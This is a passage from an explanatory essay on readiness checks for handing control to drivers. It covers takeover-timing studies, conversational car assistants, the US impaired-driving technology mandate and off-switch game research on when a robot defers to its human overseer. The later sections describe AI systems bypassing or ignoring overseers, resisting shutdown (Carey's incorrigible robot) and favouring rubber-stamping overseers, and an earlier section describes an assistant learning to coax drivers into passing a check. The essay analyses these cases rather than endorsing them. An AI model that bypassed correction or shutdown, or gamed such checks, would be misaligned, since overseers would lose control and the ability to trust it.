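*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025) comes close to testing the idea. In a simulator, 57 people each took over nine times at 100 km/h, always with seven seconds left before they would reach a collision on the road ahead. The traffic ranged from empty to 20 vehicles per kilometre, and people did an easier or harder memory task until the request came. Afterwards they said how much more or less time they would have liked.

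In heavier traffic, drivers braked harder, steered more sharply and came closer to a collision. The harder memory tasks also brought drivers closer to a collision, but had no significant effect on braking or steering. A car already has sensors that count the vehicles around it. Before adding a sensor for the driver's mental load, a designer would want to know how much the new sensor improves on a rule that gives more warning in heavy traffic.

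Liang and colleagues derived a rule from the drivers' answers. The car predicts how long the driver will need to take control and adds a buffer of 6.35 seconds if the predicted time is three seconds or less, or 5.30 seconds if it is longer. The average error between the resulting times and what people had asked for was 13% smaller than with the fixed seven seconds. But nobody drove with the adaptive timing, and the rule matched preferences that people had expressed after a different kind of handback.

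Some of the improvement may not come from adapting the warning time. Drivers generally wanted more than seven seconds, and the rule gives nearly everyone more than seven. A fixed warning of eight or nine seconds might have matched their preferences about as well. The Honeywell research has the same problem, because it didn't compare its aids with one that stayed on all the time.

The rule also gives some slower drivers less time than faster ones. A driver predicted to take 2.9 seconds to respond gets a total of 9.25 seconds, while one predicted to take 3.1 gets 8.40. A smoother formula from the same paper would avoid this drop. It is a straight line fitted to the preferred times, which rise by 0.86 seconds for each extra second that drivers take to respond.

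Takeovers went best when drivers had a buffer of five or six seconds, but the experiment cannot show that giving slow drivers extra time would make them drive like fast ones. Everyone had the same seven seconds, so the people with the most time left were those who had responded fastest. They may have been better drivers or faced an easier scene.

Other studies each supply part of the test. Li, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Drivers’ visual-distracted take-over performance model and its application on adaptive adjustment*, found that the share of time a driver's face was turned towards a distraction, together with the length of the warning, accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in how much time was left when the driver took over. They propose a method for adjusting the warning to match. Tanshi and Söffker (2024) compared a fixed seven-second warning with warnings of four, five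 and six seconds in different takeover situations, which is closer to adapting to the road than to the driver. Wintersberger, Riener and colleagues, in *Let Me Finish before I Take Over*, argue that a car should plan its interruptions so that drivers can switch safely between tasks. That seems sensible for a motorway exit ten minutes away, when there is time to let the driver finish a sentence, but it doesn't help if the lorry ahead has just lost its load.

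Longer warnings also have drawbacks. Drivers who see no reason for a request may take it for a false alarm. In one study, a nine-second interval between two warnings led people to pay more attention to their other task, and they preferred an interval of seven seconds. Liang and colleagues conclude that outcomes improve as the warning gets longer and then worsen, but they describe this pattern only in general terms. Their own experiment couldn't have found where outcomes start to worsen, because nobody in it had more than seven seconds of warning.

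The clearest result about collisions comes from an aid that did not assess the driver. In a second Michigan experiment, 12 people took over control while a red box flashed around a side mirror whenever another vehicle was about to enter their blind spot. The AAA Foundation reports that they were less likely to hit that kind of second hazard when the box flashed. The group was very small, but the result suggests that a car might help more by showing every driver where to look than by assessing which drivers already know.

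A proper test would need at least three groups of drivers. The first would get takeover requests timed by an estimate of each driver's own state. Each driver in the second would get the same timings as a partner in the first, and the third would get a fixed warning as long as the first group's average. The second group is the yoked control that Prinzel and colleagues used for the brain-wave loop. Without it, researchers couldn't tell whether a benefit came from the estimate or from longer or more varied warnings.

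An experiment to test whether a readiness check prevents crashes would also need to be large. There were no crashes in the Delft experiment's 513 takeovers, so crash rates could not be compared. If 15% of takeovers in a harder scenario ended in a crash and the check halved that rate, an experimenter would need roughly 275 takeovers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the starting rate were 1%, each group would need about 4,700. This is probably why researchers measure braking and steering instead, and why it matters so much that they haven't agreed on which of those measures indicate safety.

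### When the car talks to the driver

All of these experiments assume that the car observes the driver's behaviour without influencing it. Feng (2026), in *Human-Aware Agentic Driving*, considers cars that use language models to ask questions, explain themselves and adapt to the answers. She argues that such a car helps produce the behaviour it measures.

In her example, a driver is watching a film when the car nears unfamiliar roadworks. The car prompts him to stop the film and check the road. He glances up and replies, "I'm ready." The glance may mean that he has understood the scene, or only that he did as he was asked. The reply may mean that he can drive, that he trusts the car, or that he is being cooperative. The car must then decide what to do next, with less time left than before the prompt.

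Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of drivers approaching these roadworks are ready. Without a prompt, 80% of the ready drivers and 20% of the unready ones look at the blocked lane, so a driver who looks is about 90% likely to be ready. If the car says "please look ahead", 98% of the ready drivers and 90% of the unready ones look. A driver who looks is then only about 72% likely to be ready, barely above the 70% for all drivers. The camera still detects glances just as accurately, but a glance after the prompt is only weak evidence that the driver is ready.

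This leaves out the possibility that the request helped. A driver who looks up in response to the request may notice the cones and start to prepare, much as NASA's loop was supposed to restore attention by handing over the joystick. Feng therefore distinguishes readiness that a prompt reveals from readiness that it creates, and says that how to separate them is still an unsolved problem. She cites test-track research in which conversation changed how sleepy drivers felt and how engaged they looked, but the research did not settle whether they took over any better.

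A harder question, such as "which lane is open?", would be more informative because the driver has to understand something about the road to answer it. But at 130 km/h, the car travels 144 metres during a four-second exchange, and thinking about the answer may take attention away from the steering. Feng thinks a question is worth asking only if it improves the driving decision enough to justify the time and attention it takes, and that the car needs a plan for silence and ambiguous replies before it asks.

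She thinks existing predictors could still be useful in such a car. Some may need only adjusted thresholds, and others may need retraining on drivers who have been talking to the car. If neither is enough, the predictor should also use the conversation, including what the car asked, what the driver answered earlier and whether the driver turned down help. It should keep the driver's lasting preferences separate from their present ability, because a correct record that a driver likes to overtake doesn't show whether they are awake.

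Researchers usually check that a predictor works on people it has not seen before. Feng's main proposal is that they also hold back *interaction policies*, the rules that determine what a car says and when. A team might train a predictor on cars that only beep, then test it on cars that ask questions. If accuracy drops sharply, the predictor had learned only how people respond to beeps. The check would also matter after a software update, since a new version of the assistant could change how drivers behave even if the cameras and predictor stayed the same.

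She also asks researchers to record when the car's assistant withheld a prompt. If the assistant tends to prompt drivers on quiet roads, or drivers who usually answer, its prompts will seem to improve takeovers even if they have no effect. Assigning the prompts at random in a simulator would prevent this bias.

Feng offers no experiment of her own, so the size of the effect is unknown. It may be small for a chime that sounds the same for every driver. It is likely to be larger for an assistant that can try different wordings and keep the ones that work, especially if developers reward it when drivers pass the check. Such an assistant could learn to get almost anyone to glance and say "I'm ready." An assistant rewarded for keeping people unready could learn the opposite. She therefore wants tests to count false predictions of readiness separately from average accuracy and to follow each driver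 through the takeover.

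## The US law on cars that refuse impaired drivers

Section 24220 of the Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act, a US law of November 2021, orders the government to require technology in new passenger cars that can prevent an impaired person from driving. Under UN Regulation 157, by contrast, a driver whom the car judges inattentive can usually still take control by steering harder or braking. The road safety agency NHTSA is responsible for writing the US rule, but it had not formally proposed one by late October 2026, according to *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (Fix, 2026).

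This check applies when a person asks for control, so it is more like refusing a human takeover than delaying a handback. But most of the cars would have no automation that could drive instead, so a person the car refuses would have to find another way home.

### What the law asks for

Section 24220 allows two kinds of technology, alone or together. One monitors a person's driving to "accurately identify whether that driver may be impaired". The other detects whether the driver's blood alcohol is at or above 0.08 grams per decilitre, the usual legal limit. Either kind must also be able to "prevent or limit" use of the car.

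An alcohol sensor can check people before the car moves and enforce the limit lawmakers have chosen, but a system that judges driving has to let the person drive first. Lawmakers have not defined how much weaving makes a driver unfit. Unless NHTSA does, the software's developers will decide, and they could set a very low threshold because the law covers drivers who "may be" impaired.

The detection must be passive. NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026), a report to Congress, takes this to mean that the system works without any direct action by the people in the car. The ignition interlocks that many convicted drunk drivers must use are not passive, because the driver has to blow into a tube. A passive sensor might detect alcohol in the driver's normal breath, or use light to measure alcohol through the skin of a finger.

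The phrase "prevent or limit" is vaguer. In a July 2023 document on the law, NHTSA listed possible responses, including warnings, slowing the car, stopping it in its lane or on the shoulder, and locking the ignition or transmission. A warning alone would hardly satisfy the law, since it doesn't prevent or limit anything. Slowing the car probably would, so the law doesn't necessarily require a car that won't start.

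In its December 2024 report, NHTSA said that keeping a parked car from moving would probably work well. It was more concerned about stopping a car already on the road, because another vehicle might hit it or the stop might strand a drunk driver in an unfamiliar place.

### Five years without a rule

The law set a deadline of 15 November 2024 for the final rule. It allows an extension of up to three years, to November 2027, if the rule cannot yet meet the general requirements for US vehicle standards, which include being practicable and objective. NHTSA must report to Congress at least once a year until it issues the rule, but its reports of December 2024 and February 2026 were 14 months apart.

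NHTSA has taken one formal step so far, publishing an advance notice in January 2024 to request information before proposing a rule. It received more than 18,000 comments, about 3,000 of them unique. The notice covered impairment from alcohol, drowsiness and distraction. NHTSA left out drugs because the technology to detect them was immature and no testing protocols existed.

The sensors have also taken longer to develop than NHTSA expected. Since 2008 the agency has worked with carmakers on the Driver Alcohol Detection System for Safety, which is developing breath and touch sensors. In 2023 the agency expected a breath sensor suitable for mass production by 2024. A year later it expected one by the end of 2025, with another 18 to 24 months to build it into cars. According to the February 2026 report, the sensors are not ready for cars sold to the public. NHTSA's researchers had also reviewed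 331 technologies and found no commercial product that could identify alcohol impairment during driving.

Testing is another obstacle. Under US law, a carmaker must be able to know in advance whether a car will pass, so NHTSA needs a test that simulates a drunk driver the same way every time. It has built a prototype device that imitates a drunk driver's breath. A camera that looks for signs of drinking in a driver's face would need a different test, and the agency is still working out what that could be.

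General Motors said it was ready to introduce impairment detection, while other carmakers were quieter, according to FreightWaves' *Will NHTSA’s Anti-Drunk-Driving Tech Mandate Survive 2025?* The article lists cost, false positives and liability among the unresolved issues. Industry experts have told NHTSA that no such technology is reliable enough to support a requirement, especially one that restricts driving. They may well be right, but a carmaker has little commercial reason to perfect a device that stops its own customers from driving. The law's sponsors think a requirement will get the technology built, and Dingell and Lujan (2025), in *Dingell Lujan Letter to NHTSA on HALT Act*, pressed the agency's new head to implement the law fully.

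Opponents in Congress call the technology a "kill switch" and have tried several ways to stop it:

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Scott Perry's bill to repeal section 24220 | Still in committee in April 2026 |
| January 2026 | Thomas Massie's amendment to block funding | Failed in the House, 164 to 268 |
| April and May 2026 | Repeal amendments by Chip Roy and Eric Burlison | The section remained law |
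| June 2026 | Michael Cloud's amendment to block funding | Passed in committee, 33 to 26 |

The January vote did not follow party lines exactly. Dallas Express' *Ready for your next car to decide if you're too impaired* reports that 57 Republicans voted against Massie's amendment and four Democrats voted for it. Cloud's amendment also had a Democratic co-sponsor (Moran, 2026, *Freedom Caucus Cheers Committee Passage of Provision*). The committee then approved the whole transport spending bill by 34 to 27 and sent it to the full House, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill Blocking Drunk Driving ‘Kill Switch’* (2026). Blocking the money would leave the requirement in law, but nobody would be able to carry it out.

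The law's definition covers only technology that detects impairment and restricts the car. It does not describe an official turning off someone's car from a distance, as the phrase "kill switch" suggests. But the phrase does reflect the fact that the driver would not decide whether the car is restricted.

### How many lives it could save

In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes in which at least one driver had a blood alcohol concentration of 0.08 or higher, about 30% of all road deaths. The total for 2024 was 11,904, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Links Impaired-Driving Enforcement to Laken Riley Act* (2026). NHTSA estimates that alcohol is a causal factor in 94% of such crashes. If the 94% applies to deaths as well as crashes, technology in every car that stopped every such driver could have saved about 11,200 people in 2024.

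Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD), the main victims' group behind the law, claims the technology would save more than 10,000 lives a year. To do that, it would have to prevent about nine in ten drunk-driving deaths. That assumes nearly every car on the road has it, the sensors detect nearly every drunk driver, and very few people bypass them.

The early benefits would be much smaller because old cars stay on the road for years. If equipped cars accounted for 6% of drunk driving in the first year and the technology stopped 80% of that, it would save about 540 lives.

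MADD's *10 Things to Know About the Impaired Driving Prevention Technology Provision* also attributes more than 1,000 preventable deaths to each month of delay. These deaths would be spread over many years, because a month's delay pushes back the whole changeover to cars with the technology. The total loss is roughly one month of the full benefit. The arithmetic is sound if the technology eventually comes close to ending drunk driving, which is doubtful.

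### How many sober drivers it would refuse

Americans make an estimated 227 billion driving trips a year, or about 622 million a day. NHTSA's 2026 report compares this with a federal estimate of 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving in 2020. If each episode is one trip, about one trip in 1,800 involves an impaired driver, so a sensor will mostly be checking sober people.

The table assumes that the sensor catches 99.9% of impaired drivers and varies only how often it wrongly refuses sober ones. The last column gives the average cost per false refusal at which the harm to sober drivers would equal the value of the lives saved. It uses NHTSA's estimate that deaths from drunk driving cost society about $165 billion in 2023, which comes to roughly $1,300 per impaired trip.

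| Sober trips wrongly refused | False refusals a year | False refusals a day | Share of refusals that are wrong | Break-even cost of a false refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.3 billion | 6.2 million | 95% | $73 |
| 0.1% | 227 million | 622,000 | 64% | $730 |
| 0.01% | 23 million | 62,000 | 15% | $7,300 |
| 0.001% | 2.3 million | 6,200 | 2% | $73,000 |

At 99.9% accuracy, someone who makes two trips a day would face a false refusal about every 16 months. Nearly two-thirds of all refusals would be mistakes, but the system might still be worth having, because many false refusals would embarrass the driver and cost a taxi fare, not $730. The case looks much weaker at 99% accuracy. The calculation leaves out injuries and the price of the equipment, and an average doesn't show how much worse some false refusals would be, such as one that keeps a driver from reaching a dying parent in time.

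NHTSA wrote that a system with 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers it refused and impaired drivers it missed. If the error rate applies to every trip, that estimate is too low and fits an accuracy of 99.99% or 99.999% much better.

The agency doesn't show its calculations, but there may be reason to expect fewer errors from an alcohol sensor. NHTSA says the problem is accuracy around the legal limit. A person who has drunk nothing is far below 0.08, so most false refusals would affect people who have had a drink or two, who make only some of the 227 billion trips. Refusing someone at 0.07 is still a mistake under the law, but it is less worrying than refusing someone at zero.

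A camera-based system has no such margin, because it estimates impairment from glances, facial features and the way the car moves, and a sober person who is exhausted or upset may get the same score as a drunk one. NHTSA is not aware of any technology of either kind whose makers claim accuracy close to 99.9%.

### Who would get the false refusals

Some safe drivers could fail the check repeatedly, which an average error rate would not show. Drooping eyelids can look like drowsiness, and some people's eyes make involuntary movements that resemble an effect of alcohol. Partial facial paralysis could change the features a camera relies on, and steering with hand controls may produce unusual patterns.

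Suppose a camera wrongly refuses 10% of sober trips by drivers with a certain eye condition, which one driver in 200 has, and 0.05% of sober trips by everyone else. Overall, it wrongly refuses 0.1% of sober trips, so its maker could truthfully advertise 99.9% accuracy, even though half of the mistakes affect the 0.5% of drivers with the condition. At two trips a day, a driver with the condition gets 73 false refusals a year, while other drivers get one about every two years and nine months.

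NHTSA's reports to Congress on this law discuss false positives at length but give no error rates for particular groups. A rule that limited only the average error rate would permit the camera in the example. A better rule would set a maximum for each group of drivers that the designers can identify, including groups defined by skin tone, glasses and common medical conditions. It would also let drivers register their own baselines, as the later NASA experiments did with brain waves. Christensen and colleagues' work suggests that these baselines would need regular updating.

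A system can correctly detect that a driver is impaired but mistake the cause. The 2024 notice lists distinguishing between kinds of impairment as an unsolved problem. Whether a driver is drunk or half asleep may not matter for immediate safety, but the mistake matters a great deal to a tired nurse whose car records her as drunk.

### Whom the refusal protects

*Paternalism* means limiting someone's choice for that person's own good. It is not paternalistic for a car to stop a drunk man from driving because he might kill a pedestrian, since the pedestrian never agreed to the risk. MADD makes this argument, and its *HALT Fact Sheet* (2025) describes the technology as a feature "to protect the public". To people who want it to be optional, MADD replies that those who need it most are unlikely to choose it, and that people share, borrow and resell cars.

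The argument from harm to others is strong for drunk driving. Driving drunk is already a crime, so a car that refused only drunk drivers would take away nothing they had a right to do. But the argument supports less than its advocates sometimes claim, because the deaths that MADD hopes to prevent include those of the drunk drivers themselves, and anyone who rejects paternalism can't count all of these deaths.

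The paternalist argument is that the technology would also save the driver's own life. Its best version relies on the fact that alcohol damages judgement. Someone who insists at midnight on driving may have planned that morning to take a taxi, and would be grateful the next day to have been stopped. Philosophers call this soft paternalism, because it protects people only from choices they are in no state to make.

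Soft paternalism justifies stopping a driver only if the driver really is impaired. If the sensor misjudges a sober driver, the car overrides a considered choice. Soft paternalism also fits tiredness less well than drink, since a tired person may know exactly how tired they are and have decided that a short drive is worth the risk. Other road users could still object, so the case for stopping a tired driver has to rest mostly on protecting them.

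Harm to others cannot justify every refusal either. Grief, a headache or a crying baby can make a driver somewhat more dangerous, but few people think a car should refuse to start for a grieving person. Somebody has to decide how much added danger justifies a refusal. For alcohol, legislators set the limit at 0.08 after public debate, and a driver can dispute a reading in court. For general fitness to drive, a supplier could end up setting the limit in its software. That seems a better reason to prefer alcohol sensors to general impairment detection than any difference in accuracy.

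Several opponents object to the check itself, however accurate it is. Cloud calls it "a surveillance system that treats every law abiding American driver as a suspect". The car would check every driver on every trip, with nobody there to hear an explanation. Police checkpoints, which many people accept, also stop sober drivers to find drunk ones, but they are occasional, and a driver who fails can argue with the officer.

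### Emergencies and appeals

Someone slightly over the limit may need to drive away from a wildfire. Driving would be less dangerous than staying, and a court might well excuse it afterwards. The car can measure the alcohol but has no information about the fire, so it still uses the ordinary value of *W* in the formula for the simplest gate, when the true value is now far higher.

The law's definition of the technology does not mention emergencies, overrides or appeals. In *Driver Impairment and Privacy*, the Future of Privacy Forum calls the details in the statute "sparse" and expects the rule to settle many of them. An override that works for anyone who presses a button would undo much of the benefit, because a drunk driver could use it. A drunk driver would also insist on driving, so insisting is not evidence of fitness to drive. This is an important difference from Regulation 157, where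 insisting counts for a little because a driver who insists is often awake and has noticed something.

A limited override looks more promising. The law's phrase "prevent or limit" seems to allow a car that can be driven for a few miles at low speed with its hazard lights flashing. That would get most people away from a fire or a violent partner, and few people would be tempted to drive home from a bar so slowly and conspicuously. Such a low speed would be dangerous on a motorway, so the car would have to take account of the road.

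For ordinary mistakes, the simplest appeal is a second test. A driver refused by the passive sensor could blow into a tube. If the second test wrongly failed 1% of sober people, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, the 227 million false refusals a year would fall to about 2.3 million. If it also wrongly cleared 1% of impaired people, about 1.3 million more drunk trips would go ahead. A sober friend could blow into the tube for the driver, and the two tests might share some mistakes. Still, a second test would remove most false refusals with little downside, and it seems compatible with the law as long as the first check is passive.

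An appeal is much harder once the car is moving, because a driver cannot safely take a breath test at 110 km/h while the car is slowing down. If a camera detects possible impairment mid-journey, a warning followed by gradual slowing leaves time to correct a mistake, unlike a stop in the traffic lane.

### What the car remembers

In 2021 Jay Stanley of the American Civil Liberties Union warned that the law could produce a "privacy disaster", because Congress had left so much of the design to the government. NACDL, the US association of criminal defence lawyers, sees a risk of much broader government surveillance. Perry cited privacy, along with cost, as a reason for repeal, according to McGreevy (2026) in *Joe Biden mandated all new vehicles come installed with a 'kill switch.'* MADD partly agrees with these critics. It opposes any system that collects, stores or sells driver data, and says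 the technology should not be a tool for law enforcement.

A car could meet that standard by making the decision on board and deleting the reading at once. But without a record, a driver cannot prove that a refusal was wrong, and a regulator cannot find out whether the camera fails some groups more than others. The recorder in Regulation 157 has a similar gap, since it does not have to log when the system refuses a driver's grip on the wheel.

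As a compromise, the car could record only refusals and the result of any second test, and the driver would control the record. Regulators could then collect anonymous totals from volunteers. This would not fully satisfy the defence lawyers, because a prosecutor might demand the record after a crash. A law could forbid such demands, but it would probably have to do so explicitly.

### Europe's warnings

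The European Union has chosen a milder measure. Since 7 July 2026, new vehicles sold there must have a system that warns distracted drivers (Kresak, 2026, *European Cars Now Must Track Drivers’ Eye Movements In Name Of Safety*). Martin Krantz, who runs the Swedish supplier Smart Eye, explained that the camera works out what the driver is looking at and allows a certain time for it, which varies with speed. A driver might have two seconds to look at the speedometer, while looking at a phone can trigger a warning immediately.

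The system never takes control away, so a false alarm only irritates the driver for a moment. Regulators can therefore accept a higher error rate than they could for a car that refuses to start. It still matters if some drivers get more false alarms than others, because a driver who hears them constantly may learn to ignore all warnings. Since the driver makes the final decision, there is little need for an appeal or an emergency override, and the objection that the system is paternalistic is weak.

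A warning helps only people who are able and willing to respond to it. It may be enough for someone glancing at a phone, but a drunk driver can ignore it for the whole trip. NHTSA has also raised the risk that drivers might learn from such alerts that it is fine to look away for slightly less time than it takes to set them off.

Krantz also said that nobody would report drivers to the police, but that practice would differ between carmakers. Seeing Machines, which funded the Leeds research on readiness, has announced a camera-based system for detecting alcohol impairment. A carmaker might one day use a software update to give existing cameras a similar ability.

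## The off-switch game, in which a robot defers only to a competent human

Under the American law, a car would refuse some drivers because legislators required it to. A machine might also refuse a person's command even if nobody programmed it to refuse. If its designers tell it to do whatever is best for the person, and it calculates that the person is likely to make a mistake, ignoring the command may be the best way to follow its instructions. Researchers study this possibility with a small mathematical model called the off-switch game.

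*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced the model in response to a worry about machines with fixed goals. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to disable its off switch, even if it places no value on its own survival, because it can't fetch coffee once someone has switched it off. The paper proposed giving the robot the goal of satisfying human preferences and leaving it uncertain what those preferences are.

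### Why an uncertain robot waits

The game has one robot and one human. The robot is considering an action that would be worth some amount, *U*, to the human. She knows *U*, while the robot has only a set of probabilities for it, which is all that "believes" means in this model. The robot moves first and has three options:

- It can act at once, bypassing the human, which yields *U*.
- It can switch itself off, which yields 0.
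- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead, which yields *U*, or switches it off, which yields 0.

A rational human approves the action when *U* is positive and stops it when *U* is negative, so a robot that waits gets all the good outcomes and none of the bad ones. If it acted at once, it would also get the bad outcomes, and if it switched itself off, it would get neither. Waiting is therefore never worse than acting or switching off, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure the action is good does better by waiting, though only slightly.

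If the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −10 with probability 0.2, acting at once is worth 8 − 2 = 6 on average. Waiting for a rational human is worth 8 because she blocks every bad action, so her check adds 2 points.

The result depends on the robot being uncertain about *U*. A robot that is sure *U* is positive learns nothing from the human's answer, so it has no reason to prefer waiting, and any chance that she will answer wrongly is a reason not to wait. The human's choice must also depend on *U*. If the switch went off at random, waiting would never beat the better of the other two options.

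Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot with no idea what people want can do little for them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the robot produces the most value when its uncertainty matches the evidence it has. Extra uncertainty makes it more willing to wait but less useful, and its usefulness falls faster when it has more actions to choose from.

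### When the human makes mistakes

Real people sometimes press the wrong button. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that it would be irresponsible to offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in an automated car.

In the example above, let *e* be the probability that the human decides wrongly, whether the action is good or bad. She then approves a good action with probability 1 − *e* and a bad one with probability *e*, so waiting is worth

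0.8 × (1 − *e*) × 10 − 0.2 × *e* × 10 = 8 − 10*e*

Acting is still worth 6, so the robot waits only if it believes *e* is at most 0.2.

| Chance that the human decides wrongly | Value of waiting | Value of acting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | Wait |
| 0.05 | 7.5 | 6 | Wait |
| 0.20 | 6 | 6 | Equal |
| 0.25 | 5.5 | 6 | Act |

When the robot compares its estimate of *e* with 0.2, it is checking whether the human is ready, much as the simplest gate does with its threshold. Nobody had to program this check, since it follows from the goal of serving the human.

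Suppose the robot believes that *e* is 0.25 when it is really 0.05. It acts because it expects a better result than it would get by waiting, but it loses an average of 7.5 − 6 = 1.5 points per decision. Over 100 such decisions, a robot that never waits takes 80 good actions and 20 bad ones. If it had waited each time, the human would on average have stopped 19 of the 20 bad actions but also blocked four good ones.

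A robot that underestimates the human's competence may also be unable to discover the error. If it never waits for her decision, it doesn't find out what she would have decided, so it gets no evidence to correct its estimate.

When the good and bad outcomes are equally large, as here, the robot accepts a human error rate no higher than its own chance of being wrong. At 80% confidence it tolerates a 20% error rate, and at 99% confidence only 1%. An overconfident robot will therefore defer only to an overseer who is almost never wrong, even though the overseer is the person best placed to notice its overconfidence. Larger possible losses make the robot more tolerant. If the bad outcome were −30 instead of −10, then at 80% confidence acting would be worth 2 and waiting 8 − 14*e*, so the robot would wait for a human who was wrong up to 43% of the time.

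*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes a case with a much stricter limit. A robot, Rob, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The booking could be worth anything from −10 to 90 to her, with every value equally likely, so Rob is 90% sure she would like it. Booking without asking is worth 40 on average, and asking is worth 40.5 if her answer is always right. If her answer misleads him with probability *e*, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*e*, so Rob stops deferring once *e* exceeds about 1.2%. People's answers mislead machines more often than that, because of lies, self-deception or faulty microphones.

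Neth also distinguishes deferring to people from merely listening to them. A system that consults its overseer before every action may still give her no control over it. For example, if Alice misleads Rob 2% of the time and he is free to ignore her answer, he will book the hotel whatever she says. A "no" from her would mean about an 84% chance that she dislikes it, but the possible gain is so much larger than the possible loss that booking is still worthwhile.

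Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a different kind of error, in which people are usually wrong only when little is at stake. Assuming that the robot's beliefs about *U* follow a bell curve, they showed that the advantage of waiting is

*σ*²*s* − |*μ*|*c*

where *μ* is the value the robot expects from the action and *σ*² is the variance of its beliefs, a measure of its uncertainty. *c* is the probability that the human overrules the robot's best guess, and *s* measures how strongly her approval depends on the action's true value. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if she overruled it at random. It waits when its uncertainty and her good judgement together outweigh that loss.

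This assumption about human error is convenient, but it fits some overseers badly. The copilots of flight 447 made their worst mistakes when the stakes were highest. People who are startled, overloaded or half asleep may often do the same, and a readiness check is supposed to identify them.

### Overseers who approve everything

Two overseers can have the same error rate even though one stops too many good actions and the other lets too many bad ones through. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) account for this difference in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*. They treat a human who decides rationally with probability *p* as two possible people, one who wants what is good for her and one who wants the opposite. Their version works for any beliefs the robot might have, and the robot's best choice depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, the average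 gain if it is good, the average loss if it is bad, and the human's reliability in each of the two cases.

Let *e*₁ be the probability that she stops a good action and *e*₂ the probability that she approves a bad one. In the same example, waiting is worth 8(1 − *e*₁) − 2*e*₂. (This uses the formula in their proof, since the theorem as printed has a slip in its last term.)

| Overseer | Good actions stopped | Bad actions approved | Value of waiting | What the robot does |
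|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly always approves | 0% | 90% | 6.2 | Waits |
| Cautious | 30% | 0% | 5.6 | Acts |

The robot defers to the person who hardly ever objects and bypasses the one who catches every bad action. This is correct given the robot's objective, because good actions are four times as common as bad ones and blocking them loses a lot of value. But a robot can therefore pass a test of deference simply because its overseer has automation bias. An overseer who starts objecting more often, perhaps because the robot has begun to malfunction, may also seem less competent to the robot and lose her influence.

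### Robots that work out what people want

In the off-switch game, the human answers the robot only with a yes or a no. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies robots that receive a series of orders. It compares a robot that carries out every order with one that uses the orders to infer what the human wants and then does what seems best for her, even if she ordered something else.

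A robot that infers as well as possible what a person wants from her orders will always obey her if she never makes mistakes. If she sometimes gives the wrong order, it does better on average than a robot that always obeys. With enough orders to learn from, it follows only the ones that are best. It eventually gains most from disobeying the most error-prone people, but learning to do so takes longer because their orders are poorer evidence of what they want. A car that obeyed every command would let a child switch it to manual by accident.

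These results assume that the robot's model of the human is correct. Milli and colleagues then gave it wrong models. The most damaging error was leaving out some features the human cared about. The robot became less obedient than it should have been, and could do worse than one that simply followed orders. They call this loss "rebellion regret". Adding irrelevant features did much less harm, because the robot became more obedient and still outperformed one that always followed orders.

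Suppose a delivery robot's model includes only time and distance, and its owner keeps sending it the long way round to avoid a school. The model can't explain these orders, so the robot attributes them to human error. It therefore judges the owner least reliable when she knows something it doesn't, and it takes the short route.

The robot can also misjudge how error-prone the human is. This changes the behaviour of the robot that would be best if its model were correct, but doesn't affect a simpler robot that picks whichever preferences make the orders it has seen most probable. The simpler robot is also at least as willing as any other inferring robot to follow the first order it receives. Milli and colleagues used this to build a safeguard. The robot obeys the first ten orders while checking how often, based on its model, it would have followed each one as a first order. If it would often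 have disobeyed, this suggests that the model is missing something, so the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, the safeguard helped when the model was missing features and did no lasting harm when it wasn't.

The check can fail if the error is elsewhere in the robot's software. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) imagines a robot whose software confuses a good action with a bad one. The human keeps ordering the good action, and the robot records that it predicted her perfectly. When the trial period ends, it performs the bad action every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every command to stop.

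Milli and colleagues concluded that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that for now designers should make them err on the side of obedience.

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) combines this kind of learning with the original game. In a *signalling game*, a player with private information sends a message to a player without it. Here the message is a list of the human's choices, such as which of two amounts of butter makes the better risotto. The robot estimates her tastes from the list. It can then cook a new recipe at once, keep to the old one or ask her. She is *boundedly rational*: she chooses as well as her limited abilities allow. She may pick the worse of two nearly equal recipes, but rarely when one is much better.

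| | Robot is certain what she likes | Robot is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Human is rational | Asking is as good as any other choice | Asking is always best |
| Human is boundedly rational | Asking is never best | Asking is best if the robot's uncertainty is large enough compared with her errors |

If asking has any downside, such as taking a moment of the human's time, a robot that is certain never asks, even when the human is rational. Overseers who find questions annoying and designers who penalise a machine for interrupting therefore weaken its reason to defer.

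Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 error-prone choices. When the robot kept only its best estimate of the human's tastes, as an ordinary neural network might, it never asked the human. They conclude that designers should avoid models that don't represent uncertainty. That seems sound, although the simulation mostly illustrates what they had already proved. They also treat any decision not to ask as disabling the off switch, which goes too far because a robot that starts cooking without permission may still have a working switch.

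### When the human lacks information

A robot can have a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show this with an assistant program that has to delete some files. The human's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The program has obtained code that works properly on only one version, and only the program knows which. All four combinations are equally likely:

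| | Code for version 1.0 | Code for version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Computer runs 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

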